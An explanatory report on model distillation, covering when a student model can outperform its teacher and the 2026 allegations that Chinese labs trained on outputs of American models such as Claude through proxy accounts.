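The proof assumes that the student gives each answer as often as its teachers did, that the follower trains on every answer it collects, and that the teachers all answer the same mix of questions. It also leaves out anything the student learns from other sources.

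### Averaging out random errors

A student can beat a teacher whose mistakes vary from one attempt to the next. Suppose a teacher answering a question with four options picks the right one 40% of the time and each wrong one 20% of the time. A student that copies these odds exactly is also right 40% of the time. But if the student always gives its most likely answer, it is right every time, because the right answer is more likely than any of the wrong ones.

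Lowering the sampling temperature moves the student towards that vote, since it makes likely answers even more likely. This reduces accuracy when the teacher keeps making the same mistake. In the last column below, the teacher picks the right answer 30% of the time, one particular wrong answer 50% of the time and the other two 10% each.

| Student's temperature | Right answers if the teacher's errors are scattered | Right answers if the teacher repeats one error |
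| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 40% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 57% | 25% |
| 0.25 | 84% | 11% |
| Close to 0 | 100% | 0% |

Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on chess. They trained small, 50-million-parameter models to continue written records of games from the website Lichess. One model saw only games by players rated up to 1,000, another up to 1,300 and a third up to 1,500. They didn't give the models the rules or the players' ratings. At a temperature close to zero, the first two models played at a level of roughly 1,500, well above anyone in their training data. At a temperature of 1, they showed no such advantage.

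The improvement came mostly from a few positions in each game. Lowering the temperature raised the first model's estimated chance of winning by about two percentage points on average, but by more than five in some positions. This fits the idea that weak players often play reasonably until they blunder, and that different players blunder in different ways.

The model trained on games by players rated up to 1,500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues suspect that those games were too alike, and they found that stronger players' moves varied less in common positions. They also stress that removing errors is not evidence that a model can find solutions no expert could.

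A follower copying an AI model gains less from this route than the chess results suggest, because the model's owner can lower its temperature, which human players can't do to themselves. DeepSeek, for instance, raised R1-Zero's score by taking a majority vote over its answers, without training a student. A follower could train a student on the answers that win such votes, and the student might then match the teacher's majority-vote score in one attempt, but the owner could train a student this way too.

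### Keeping only the correct answers

When a checker exists, the follower can ask the teacher for several answers to each question and throw away the wrong ones, instead of relying on a vote. Even a teacher that solves a hard problem only once in ten attempts will usually solve it at least once in 16. The filtered training set is better than the teacher's usual output.

Ant Group and Renmin University tried this with a trillion-parameter model in *Ring-Zero* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026). They first trained a base model by reinforcement learning with no example traces. They sampled several answers per problem from the resulting model, kept the shortest correct one and had the model cut redundant steps. Then they fine-tuned the original base model on those answers. The retrained model beat its teacher on all seven mathematics benchmarks they used. The table shows results for two competitions,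 along with results for a smaller base model.

| Model | AIME 2026 | HMMT, February 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 trillion parameters, first round of reinforcement learning (the teacher) | 84.2 | 66.2 |
| Same base model, fine-tuned on the teacher's selected answers | 88.1 | 71.2 |
| The fine-tuned model after more reinforcement learning | 92.5 | 78.1 |
| 104 billion parameters, reinforcement learning only | 65.3 | 50.3 |
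| 104 billion parameters, fine-tuned on the teacher's answers | 78.0 | 62.6 |

The gain of about four points on AIME 2026 can't all be credited to filtering, because the selected answers were also shorter and the retraining removed numerical errors that had built up during reinforcement learning. In the OpenThoughts experiments, dropping wrong answers made no significant difference. Filtering may matter most on problems that the teacher usually gets wrong, but neither experiment tests those problems separately.

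The smaller student stayed below the teacher, though it did much better than with reinforcement learning alone. A student can surpass its teacher by choosing better answers only if it has enough capacity.

### Combining teachers with different strengths

Suppose one teacher gets 90% of programming questions right and 50% of science questions, while another does the reverse. Each averages 70%. A student that learns from a random mixture of their answers also averages 70%, as the theorem requires. If the student instead learns programming from the first teacher and science from the second, it can average 90%.

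Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, give the condition for two teachers, $a$ and $b$. Let $r_a(x)$ be the average score of teacher $a$ on question $x$, and $g_a(x)$ the share of training answers to $x$ that come from it. The student can beat both only if

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[(r_a(x)-r_b(x))\,(g_a(x)-g_b(x))\big] > 0$$

Each teacher has to supply more of the answers to the questions it is better at. People writing on the web do this only to the extent that they stick to what they know. A follower that queries several models can choose which one answers each question.

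To test this, they invented a world of fictional people and places, created simulated experts who each knew part of it, and trained GPT-2 on what the experts wrote. When each expert knew only 1% or 10% of the facts, the student came close to perfect accuracy if there were enough experts and they wrote mostly about their own specialities. In another test, the experts' errors were random. A student trained on a hundred experts who each got about 20% of the facts right got more than 80% right.

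Combining two experts' knowledge to answer questions that neither could answer was much harder. A larger student, based on a Llama model with a billion parameters, had learned nearly all the separate facts but answered only 34% of questions that needed one fact from each of two experts. Simple shortcuts would have scored 20%. Writing out the intermediate step raised the student's score to over 60%. So a student may learn all the facts its teachers have learned and still often fail to combine them.

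These experts were simulated, but work with real models also shows that the best teacher depends on the task. *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* (2026) trained students of under a billion parameters to summarise and classify articles. On summaries, a teacher trained to reason scored 88.6 and its student 75.1, while a teacher of the same size without that training scored 68.8 and its student 56.9. A third student, with a larger teacher and extra synthetic data, was slightly worse than the best student at summaries but clearly the best at classification. Small students like these stay below their teachers on summaries, so combining teachers would help them but might not take them past the best teacher in any field. Xiaomi's larger student equalled or passed its specialist teachers in most fields, but it had access to the teachers' probabilities.

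### How the student's own quality matters

Busbridge and colleagues measured how far the result depends on the student. They trained students and teachers of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on web text and recorded each model's loss, which is lower when the model predicts text better. They found that a student's loss $L_S$ follows

$$L_S = L_T + \frac{1}{L_T^{\,c_0}}\left(1+\left(\frac{L_T}{\tilde L_S\, d_1}\right)^{1/f_1}\right)^{-c_1 f_1}\left(\frac{A}{N_S^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D_S^{\beta}}\right)^{\gamma}$$

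Here $L_T$ is the teacher's loss, $N_S$ is the number of parameters in the student, and $D_S$ is the number of tokens it trains on. $\tilde L_S$ is the loss the student would have reached by ordinary training on the same amount of text. The other letters are constants fitted to the data. The law matched the measurements to within about 1%, and the teacher's size affected the student's loss only through the teacher's own loss.

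Everything after $L_T$ measures how badly the student imitates the teacher. A larger student, or one that trains on more text, imitates better, so its loss falls towards the teacher's. Improving the teacher lowers $L_T$ but raises the rest of the formula, because a better teacher is harder to imitate. The drop in $L_T$ is larger than the rise for a student that learns well, but for a weak student the rise eventually outweighs the drop, and a stronger teacher then produces a worse student. Busbridge and colleagues call this the capacity gap. A small student therefore learns best from a moderately good teacher, and the ideal teacher gets stronger as the student grows.

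Language models show a similar mismatch when they learn from text. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) reports that a correct reasoning trace may still be of little use to a particular student. It measures usefulness by giving the student the first part of a trace and counting how often the student can finish the solution. But a stronger teacher often helps. Tang and colleagues fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on 100,000 traces from their own model. The Qwen model scored 78.4%, nearly six points above DeepSeek's student of the same size, which was trained on eight times as many samples.

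Every factor in the second part of the formula is positive, so the formula never predicts a lower loss for a student than for its teacher. In some runs, however, the student did end with a lower loss. The same averaging that helped the chess models may explain this, with a capable student learning the teacher's regular behaviour and smoothing over part of its noise.

A real follower has another advantage over the students in these experiments, which learned only from the teacher's probabilities. The follower's base model was already trained on trillions of tokens of ordinary text. If that base model is better than the teacher's, the student can learn a way of reasoning from the teacher and apply it to knowledge the teacher lacks.

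The same work shows why copying depends on someone else having paid to train the teacher. A developer that had to train a teacher just to produce one student would always get a better student by spending the whole budget on training the student directly.

### Continuing with reinforcement learning

Once a student model has learned to imitate its teacher, the developer can train it on its own attempts. The trillion-parameter model gained another 4.4 points on AIME 2026 this way. This training rewards correct answers whether or not the teacher would have given them, so the teacher's score is no longer a limit.

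Some researchers think a different limit replaces it. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argued in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that reinforcement learning only makes a model more reliable at problems it could already solve. They measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. Models trained with reinforcement learning beat their base models when each had one attempt, but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems in 128 attempts than its trained version.

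A made-up example shows how both results can be true. Suppose a base model solves one problem in 10% of attempts and another in 2%. After reinforcement learning, it solves the first in 90% of attempts and never solves the second. Its average success rate on a single attempt rises from 6% to 45%. But given 256 attempts at each problem, the base model almost certainly solves both, while the trained model solves only the first.

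When Yue and colleagues read the base model's correct answers to its hardest grade-school problems, they found at least one with valid reasoning for 24 of the 25 problems, so lucky guesses don't explain the result. They also found that a model distilled from R1 solved more problems than its base model, however many attempts the two were allowed. They argue that copying a stronger teacher can add abilities, whereas reinforcement learning makes existing ones more reliable.

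### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

Several later studies support that account. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) got results comparable to reinforcement learning by choosing a base model's samples more cleverly, with no further training. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) looked at 29 grade-school problems that a small model solved only after reinforcement learning. The base model solved all 29 when given 64 attempts at each. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) reports that training changed which answers a model gave but not how it represented arithmetic errors internally. *Breaking the Capability Ceiling of LLM Post-Training by Reintroducing Markov States* (2026) interprets the evidence as showing that reinforcement learning extends a base model's abilities modestly at most.

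Others have found that training can produce abilities the base model did not show at all. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, the starting model failed every programming puzzle in 128 attempts, and staged training raised its score to 100%. *h1* (2025) trained a model on gradually longer chains of grade-school problems. The trained model then did better than the starting model on chains of six to eight steps, longer than any in its training, even when both had 128 attempts. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning can build a new skill by combining simpler ones the model already has.

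The choice of tasks explains some of the disagreement. In a controlled study, *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found real gains only when pre-training had left room for improvement and the tasks were just beyond what the model could reliably do. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked individual problems through training. The model learned to solve some problems that the base model could not solve in 256 attempts, but it lost the ability to solve a growing number of others. Training only on the hardest problems raised the total number of solvable problems above the base model's, while training on easier ones could lower it.

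The stage of training may explain more of it. Most of these studies used small models, but Tang and colleagues used one with a trillion parameters. The share of problems it solved at least once in 1,024 attempts rose early in training and then levelled off, while its score with one attempt kept rising. They conclude that reinforcement learning first discovers solutions and then makes the model more reliable at finding them. They still think it can't supply mathematical ideas that were missing from pre-training. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) likewise says that going beyond the base model's range requires additions such as distillation, search, tools or a sequence of harder tasks.

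As of 2026, the claim that reinforcement learning never adds abilities looks wrong, but ordinary training on familiar kinds of problem seems mostly to make models more reliable. Part of the dispute is about what counts as having an ability. A model with a one-in-a-thousand chance of solving a problem on each attempt will fail 128 times in a row about 88% of the time, so it would usually look unable to solve it. Raising its success rate to 90% is, in theory, only sharpening an existing ability, but it gives users a model that usually solves a problem it almost never solved before.

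A student model could pass its teacher without discovering anything new, by copying the teacher's range of abilities and then making them more dependable. Most benchmarks score a model on one attempt, and most customers judge it the same way. Both camps agree that reinforcement learning improves results on one attempt, and there is still a lot of room for improvement. In tests with a 7-billion-parameter model, Yue and colleagues found that whichever training algorithm they used, the trained model scored over 40 points lower with one attempt than the base model did with 256.

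### Claude Sonnet and Claude Opus

Nathan Lambert's example of a student model passing its teacher comes from Anthropic, the company that has complained most about distillation. In Interconnects, he recalls that Claude Sonnet was once Anthropic's flagship, ahead of the larger Opus. He thinks this was Sonnet 3.5, and that much of its lead came from Anthropic distilling it well from versions of Opus. He writes that saying Chinese models can never pass American ones because they rely on distillation is like saying Sonnet could never beat Opus. He considers it unlikely that Chinese models will pass American ones, but not impossible.

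Lambert is inferring how Anthropic trained the model, and the example may be weaker than it looks. He also says that leading labs keep some models internal just to generate training data. If Sonnet learned from an unreleased version of Opus, it could have beaten the Opus on sale without beating its teacher. The example still shows that the best model a company sells can be a student.

### What the ceiling limits

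A student model can pass its teacher if its developer filters the teacher's answers, combines several teachers, starts from a better base model or adds reinforcement learning. The teacher's ability is a ceiling only when the teacher's unfiltered answers are the developer's sole source of improvement.

These methods work better in some fields than in others. Filtering and reinforcement learning need a way to tell good results from bad, which is easy in mathematics and programming but hard in tasks such as planning a research project. Combining teachers does little to teach a student the leader's newest abilities, because no other model has them yet. A follower is therefore likely to pass its teacher first where results are easy to judge. Kimi K3, for example, has beaten Claude Fable 5 at coding web pages.

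A student that overtakes the model it copied may still trail the leader, which may have a better model by then. The leader can apply all of these methods to its own model, with full access to the model's probabilities and usually with more computing power. To take the lead, a follower has to improve its copy faster than the leader improves the original.

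## What the Chinese labs are accused of taking, and what they gained

Since January 2025, American companies and officials have accused at least eight Chinese developers of training on the outputs of American models. The accusers have published counts of requests, descriptions of what the labs asked for and lists of the models they used, but no logs or training data. Nobody outside the labs has measured how much any Chinese model improved as a result.

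### OpenAI and DeepSeek

The dispute began with DeepSeek's R1. According to Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*, OpenAI said in early 2025 that it and Microsoft had been banning accounts they suspected of distilling its models, and that DeepSeek was one of the companies it had investigated. According to Interconnects, the specific charge was that DeepSeek had obtained reasoning traces that OpenAI's API normally hides. OpenAI released no evidence that outsiders could check.

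In February 2026, OpenAI took its complaint to the House of Representatives' committee on China. Semafor reports that its letter described the signs of distillation the company looks for, including users who score the model's answers, try to extract its reasoning or generate large amounts of synthetic data. Someone building a training set would do all of these things, but researchers who test models also score answers in bulk, so these signs aren't enough to establish distillation without other evidence.

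DeepSeek's denials are narrow. It said that it hadn't deliberately added synthetic data to its base model's training text, and that R1 hadn't copied reasoning examples from OpenAI. Neither statement rules out using a rival's model to write other kinds of examples or to grade answers. In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI listed what DeepSeek had taken, and most of the items fell into these categories, such as legal tasks, creative and workplace writing, and question answering. The agencies also say that DeepSeek targeted reasoning, which is harder to reconcile with its account.

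### Anthropic's first count

Anthropic gave the first detailed numbers in February 2026. It attributed over 150,000 exchanges with Claude to DeepSeek, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 13 million to MiniMax. The exchanges came from about 24,000 accounts, an average of roughly 690 each.

Anthropic says it identified each lab with high confidence from IP addresses, request metadata and infrastructure, and in some cases from other companies that had seen the same actors. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent requests in coordinated patterns, and the metadata led to particular researchers. The metadata from Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of its senior staff. The timing of MiniMax's requests matched its public product plans, and Anthropic watched that campaign from data collection to the model's launch.

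This is good evidence about who sent the requests, if Anthropic describes it accurately, but much weaker evidence about what the labs did with the answers.

DeepSeek had Claude reconstruct the reasoning behind finished answers, grade answers against lists of criteria, and answer politically sensitive questions in ways that would satisfy Chinese censors. Moonshot and MiniMax mostly wanted coding and agent work, where a model uses tools over many steps. Moonshot later tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning traces as well.

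Moonshot has denied developing its models through distillation, according to IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*. In an April memo, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, accused mostly China-based actors of using proxy accounts to extract abilities from American models, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). PC Gamer reports that the memo said the government had information indicating this, and that the Chinese embassy called the claim "pure slander".

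### Alibaba and the larger counts of 2026

In June 2026, Reuters saw a letter in which Anthropic accused Alibaba of the largest distillation campaign Anthropic knew of. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* (2026), by the American think tank SCSP, puts the alleged campaign at over 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts between April 22 and June 5. SCSP warns that such counts are the provider's allegations and that nobody has independently verified them. Alibaba had not responded to a request for comment from the Chinese newspaper Global Times.

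Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covered seven labs and raised Alibaba's total to over 151 million exchanges between May and July. At its peak, Alibaba's campaign sent nearly 3 million requests a day from more than 3,500 accounts, an average of one request per account about every 100 seconds. Anthropic says Alibaba used the transcripts to train versions 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 of its Qwen models.

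The two Alibaba counts overlap in May and early June, so adding them would count some exchanges twice. If the first count was complete, at least 122 million exchanges came after June 5. Alibaba's daily rate would then have risen from about 640,000 exchanges to over 2 million.

Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the labs mostly reach it through proxy services, which resell access and hide who is using it. Some of these services also save their customers' conversations with Claude and sell them. Anthropic says SenseTime, another Chinese AI company, bought such transcripts, and that MiniMax set up its own proxy service through a shell company.

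Proxies make the counting harder. Anthropic found that some accounts in a pool used by Alibaba also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. SCSP points out that a company's use of a proxy doesn't by itself prove that it is distilling anything.

Anthropic claims that Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and returned Claude's answers as if their own models had written them. Moonshot allegedly did this with almost 300,000 requests in ten days, some containing sensitive data, and saved at least some of the exchanges. Xiaomi allegedly replayed its users' conversations through Claude without showing the users the results.

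For training, this would be valuable material, because it pairs hard-to-get prompts from real customers with a stronger model's answers.

### Turning exchanges into training data

After Anthropic's first post, Nathan Lambert of Interconnects roughly estimated how many tokens the exchanges contained. If each exchange had 10,000 to 25,000 tokens, the 16.4 million exchanges by Moonshot and MiniMax would total about 150 to 400 billion tokens. That is roughly 40 to 100 times Epoch AI's figure of 4 billion for distilling R1.

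The table applies Lambert's assumption to each count that Anthropic has published, leaving out the June figure for Alibaba because of the overlap.

| Lab and period | Exchanges | Tokens, in billions | Multiple of the R1 amount |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek, February report | 150,000 | 1.5–3.8 | 0.4–0.9 |
| Moonshot, February report | 3.4 million | 34–85 | 9–21 |
| MiniMax, February report | 13 million | 130–325 | 33–81 |
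| Xiaomi, 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 4–10 | 1–2.5 |
| Zhipu, 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 34–85 | 9–21 |
| DeepSeek, 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 121–303 | 30–76 |
| Moonshot, May to July | 23 million | 230–575 | 58–144 |
| Alibaba, May to July | 151 million | 1,510–3,775 | 378–944 |

MiniMax's total could easily fill a post-training dataset. Olmo 3's had 20 billion tokens, and Lambert thinks ten times that would be very reasonable. Alibaba's total would be a large fraction of the 5.5 trillion tokens used to pre-train Olmo 3. At an illustrative $10 per million tokens, Alibaba's total would have cost $15 million to $38 million, which is expensive for a dataset but cheap compared with what leading developers spend on computing.

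These estimates could be far too high for agent work, because an agent usually sends the whole record of its work back to the model with each request. For example, if a task takes 50 requests and each adds 1,000 tokens to the record, the first request involves 1,000 tokens and the last 50,000. The average is about 25,000, the top of Lambert's range. Multiplying that average by 50 requests gives nearly 1.3 million tokens, but the finished transcript contains only 50,000, and the rest are repeats.

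If each exchange added only 1,000 new tokens, Moonshot and MiniMax would have collected about 16 billion tokens by February, or four times the R1 amount. Alibaba would have collected about 150 billion. The agencies' phrase, "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges", fits this lower estimate better than Lambert's, but it is too vague to show which is right.

Many exchanges also produced no text for a student model to copy. Anthropic attributed over 3 million exchanges in one ten-day period to Zhipu, and says most of them were used to clean up traces Zhipu had already collected. Labs also throw away bad or duplicated answers. The number of tokens used in training could therefore be well below even the lower estimate.

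### Why DeepSeek's first share looks negligible

Lambert thought the 150,000 exchanges would have a negligible effect on DeepSeek's next large model, V4. At 25,000 tokens each, the exchanges would contain nearly as much text as it takes to distil R1, so the table might seem to contradict him.

But the R1 figure is for small models learning from a much stronger teacher. DeepSeek trained those models on 800,000 samples, over five times the number of exchanges Anthropic counted. V4 is much larger and was trained on more than 32 trillion tokens, so 3.8 billion tokens is about 0.01% of the total. It also went through a lot of reinforcement learning.

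The type of request also matters, because a grade or a rewritten political answer contains far less to learn from than a worked solution in mathematics. Lambert guesses that a small team at DeepSeek was running an experiment without most of their colleagues knowing. The data could still have helped with something narrow, since small models in the OpenThoughts experiments improved noticeably with about 100,000 examples, but it seems unlikely to account for V4 as a whole.

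That judgement doesn't cover DeepSeek's later activity. Anthropic counted 12.1 million exchanges in two weeks of July, about 80 times the February total. DeepSeek had already released V4 by then, so those exchanges could have helped only later models.

### How much better the models became

Anthropic says its own research found that distillation gives significant gains in coding, agent work and reasoning, from fewer exchanges than the labs collected. It says the research also found that a distilled model can become better at dangerous tasks in biology and hacking even when the copied text contains little about either. These are the most direct claims anyone has made about what the labs gained, but Anthropic gave no scores, model sizes or amounts of data.

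MiniMax would make the best test case, because Anthropic saw both the requests and the release that followed. Even there, a proper comparison would need a second version of the model, which only MiniMax could have made, trained the same way but without Claude's answers.

Lambert believes the amounts of data that MiniMax and Moonshot took could meaningfully improve a model's post-training, but he doesn't consider them crucial to these labs' post-training abilities. He doubts that anyone could easily express the benefit as months of lag. A lab with a billion tokens from Claude still has to work out how to use them.

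Some of the gains came from using Claude for engineering work. According to the September report, Alibaba used it to develop reinforcement learning environments and research model architecture, and SenseTime used it to write a distillation pipeline and monitor training runs. The agencies say MiniMax used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, for software development. American companies routinely use the same models in similar ways. This help speeds up a lab's research without transferring Claude's abilities to its model, so counting it as copying overstates how much was copied and may understate how useful access to Claude was.

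### The agencies' advisory and its dates

The joint advisory named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai (Zhipu), and said they had probably acted with the Chinese government's knowledge. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) reports that Z.ai had taken billions of tokens from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 by mid-2026. The agencies didn't publish a count for each company or explain how they knew which data had gone into which model.

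The advisory's dates for DeepSeek are inconsistent. It lists 12 American models that DeepSeek used "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train R1 and V3, but DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, when most of the 12 didn't exist yet.

| Models on the advisory's list | Release | Available before R1? | Available by mid-2025? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4, GPT-4o | 2023 and 2024 | Yes | Yes |
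| Claude 3.7, Claude Sonnet 4, previews of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash | February to May 2025 | No | Yes |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | No | Barely |
| GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | No | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | No | No |

The table leaves out "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano", which are not exact OpenAI product names. They probably refer to small versions of GPT-4o or GPT-4.1.

Later versions of DeepSeek's models may explain most of the problem. DeepSeek updated R1 in May 2025 and released V3.1 that August and V3.2 in December. If the agencies meant the whole R1 and V3 families, GPT-5 could have been a source for V3.2. The agencies also list Gemini 3 Pro as a source for MiniMax's M2, although Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, a month after MiniMax released M2. MiniMax released an updated version, M2.1, in December. The agencies therefore seem to use one name for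 a series of models.

This still doesn't explain how DeepSeek could have used GPT-5 by mid-2025. Either the period is wrong or the list includes models DeepSeek used later.

Going by the dates, the only models on the advisory's list that could have been used to train the original R1, which started the dispute, are GPT-4, GPT-4o and perhaps a smaller related model. None of these is a reasoning model, and OpenAI's o1, the obvious source of reasoning traces at the time, isn't on the list. The advisory therefore doesn't support the charge that R1 learned to reason by copying OpenAI's traces, although the agencies may have evidence they haven't published.

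Other parts of the advisory look hastily assembled. The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model that Moonshot could have used without a fraudulent account. It also counts Gemini 2.5 Flash Image twice, once under its nickname, Nano Banana. This is a reason not to rely on the advisory for which model was trained on which other model's outputs, but it doesn't mean that the main accusation is false.

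The agencies also call DeepSeek's quoted training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of the distilled data. The figure covers only the computing for V3's training, but the distilled data would be a small part of what it omits. At $10 per million tokens, DeepSeek would have had to buy 560 billion tokens to double the total, more than Lambert's highest estimate for Moonshot and MiniMax together. Failed experiments and earlier research probably cost far more than the data.

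### Kimi K3 and Claude Fable 5

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026. Six days later, Kratsios accused it of covertly distilling American models, including Claude Fable 5, on a large scale. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that another official called it "a heist of invaluable American Intellectual Property". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions could follow within weeks, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation*. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, would not confirm that Moonshot had used distillation to build K3, though OpenAI had complained about Chinese distillation for more than a year.

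Several AI experts called the accusation political or reckless and pointed out that nobody holds copyright in a model's output. The copyright point concerns whether copying is theft, not whether Moonshot copied anything. Moonshot employee Randy Xian addressed the second question, joking that his company must have trained a new frontier model in 15 days, since Fable became public on July 1 and K3 came out on July 15.

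Fable actually launched on June 9. Xian's date probably reflects the suspension that followed, which would have left less time to collect Fable's answers. According to Zvi's *On Kimi K3*, K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which made it the largest open model so far. Even the full 37 days would have left time to use Fable's answers only in post-training.

Informed observers disagree about whether distillation from Fable improved K3. Zvi thinks distillation from Claude, probably mostly from Fable, clearly contributed but is "nothing close to the whole story". Lambert, in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, says Fable probably had no effect on K3 because there was too little time. The agencies say Moonshot took significant amounts of Fable's data to train K3.

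Anthropic's September report suggests otherwise. It describes Moonshot's campaign at length and says most of the customer requests that Moonshot relayed went to Opus, an older line of Claude models, but it never mentions Fable in connection with Moonshot. It says only one of its distillation cases involved a model of Fable's class. The only attempt on Fable it describes is by Zhipu, which gave up when Fable's safeguards got in the way. If Anthropic had caught Moonshot copying Fable, its best public model, it would have had good reason to say so, although it may have left the case out for some other reason.

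K3 sometimes identifies itself as Claude, as other Chinese models have done. Lambert attributes this to models picking up phrases that occur often in their training text. He thinks the habit probably comes from copied reasoning traces, since Claude would seldom name itself in final answers. A developer could also collect such phrases by accident from web pages that quote Claude. If the habit does come from distillation, it suggests that a Claude model was copied but not which one, because traces from Opus and Fable would teach the same name.

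K3 came first in a ranking of models at coding web pages, but solved only about 39% of the problems in FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems on which the best models scored close to 90%. Moonshot could have got these uneven results by copying Claude mainly for coding, which was among the targets Anthropic named in February. It could equally have got them by concentrating its own reinforcement learning on coding, where results are easy to check.

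Zvi thinks K3 is at least four months behind the best closed models, and his best guess is six. He also thinks its post-training is closer to the frontier than its pre-training. We would expect this if copying had helped, since copied text is used mostly in post-training, but a lab with good researchers and too few chips would show the same pattern even without copying.

SCSP scores K3 at 158 on the ECI and Fable at 163. An early, unofficial estimate quoted by Zvi put K3 exactly on the trend line for Chinese models. An unusual boost from Fable should have put K3 above the line, so the estimate suggests that Moonshot didn't get one. It doesn't rule out a steady benefit from copying, because the earlier models that define the line may also have learned from American ones.

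The evidence that Moonshot trained on Claude is fairly strong. It includes Anthropic's two counts, the staff profiles that matched Anthropic's metadata, and K3's tendency to call itself Claude. The evidence is weak that Moonshot copied Fable in particular, or that K3's strength comes mainly from copying.

### Reports about GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI made a new accusation on September 30, saying it had disrupted a campaign to extract its models' hidden reasoning (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). The campaign dated back to July and involved more than 15,000 users. OpenAI linked a core group of them to people associated with Moonshot.

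In late October, The Information reported that Moonshot and DeepSeek had relied heavily on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to train their newest models, Kimi K3.1 Pro and an upgraded V4.1-Flash. The Indian Express' *DeepSeek, Moonshot used OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra to train latest models* says that the report cited people with direct knowledge and that none of the three companies immediately responded to questions. IBTimes UK notes that nobody has published server logs, account records or training data to support the claim.

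The timing allows for a round of post-training. OpenAI began releasing Astra in early September, and DeepSeek launched its upgrade about six weeks later, on October 17. Both Chinese models are updates of existing ones, so neither lab would have had to repeat pre-training. If the report is right, this is the clearest case so far of followers using a leader's newest model within weeks of its release. But the report is based on anonymous sources, and "relied heavily" could mean anything from a few thousand traces to most of a training set.

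### China's reply

Chinese officials have defended distillation more than they have denied it. When American officials raised it at talks in Chengdu in July 2026, the Chinese side called it a standard technique and said it was open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no firm commitments, according to Reuters in NDTV's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*.

A stronger countercharge is that American companies want to stop others from using methods they use themselves. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) quotes Tian Feng, who accuses Anthropic of trying to "kick away the ladder" and protect a monopoly. Tian used to run a research institute at SenseTime, which Anthropic accused three months later. His argument has some force, since Elon Musk has admitted that xAI used OpenAI's outputs. But the American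 complaint also covers false identities, stolen payment details and hidden resale, which ordinary distillation doesn't require.

Reuters also reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company filings and government documents. In a paper from November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translating them with another OpenAI model and using the resulting 10,750 examples to train a Qwen model with 72 billion parameters. They warned that relying too much on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs.

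The documents show that Chinese researchers openly trained on American outputs and that companies later automated the process. Beijing encourages distillation as a way to make AI cheaper for manufacturers. Much of this work is meant to produce small models for particular jobs, so it is weak evidence of whether a lab such as DeepSeek or Moonshot can catch up at the frontier.

### Western models with Chinese teachers

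Copying also goes in the other direction. Olmo 3 and OpenThoughts 3 relied on reasoning traces from Chinese models, and Thinking Machines, an American company, has used outputs from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5.

These developers didn't need false accounts, because the Chinese companies publish their models' weights and generally allow others to build on them. The developers can also read the teacher's full reasoning and its probabilities, neither of which a Chinese lab can get from Claude.

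This makes it harder to tell where a model's abilities came from. If Kimi learned partly from Claude's outputs, a Western developer that trains its own model on Kimi's answers may give that model some of Claude's abilities without sending Claude a request.

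## Whether leaders can close off their outputs

A developer can try to keep rivals from training on its model's outputs in several ways. It can forbid this in its terms of service, check who its customers are, hide part of what the model writes, alter the rest, or decline to sell access at all. The stronger measures tend to be worse for honest customers. Rivals have got around most of these measures, though by late 2026 there were some signs that they had begun to slow Chinese labs.

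### What the contracts forbid

OpenAI's terms restrict customers from using its models' output to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic's terms restrict training competing systems without permission, according to a Reuters report in the Khaleej Times, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026). The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms* describes the general rule more loosely: AI companies tolerate distillation for smaller, less advanced systems, but their terms forbid using it to replicate a leading model without authorisation.

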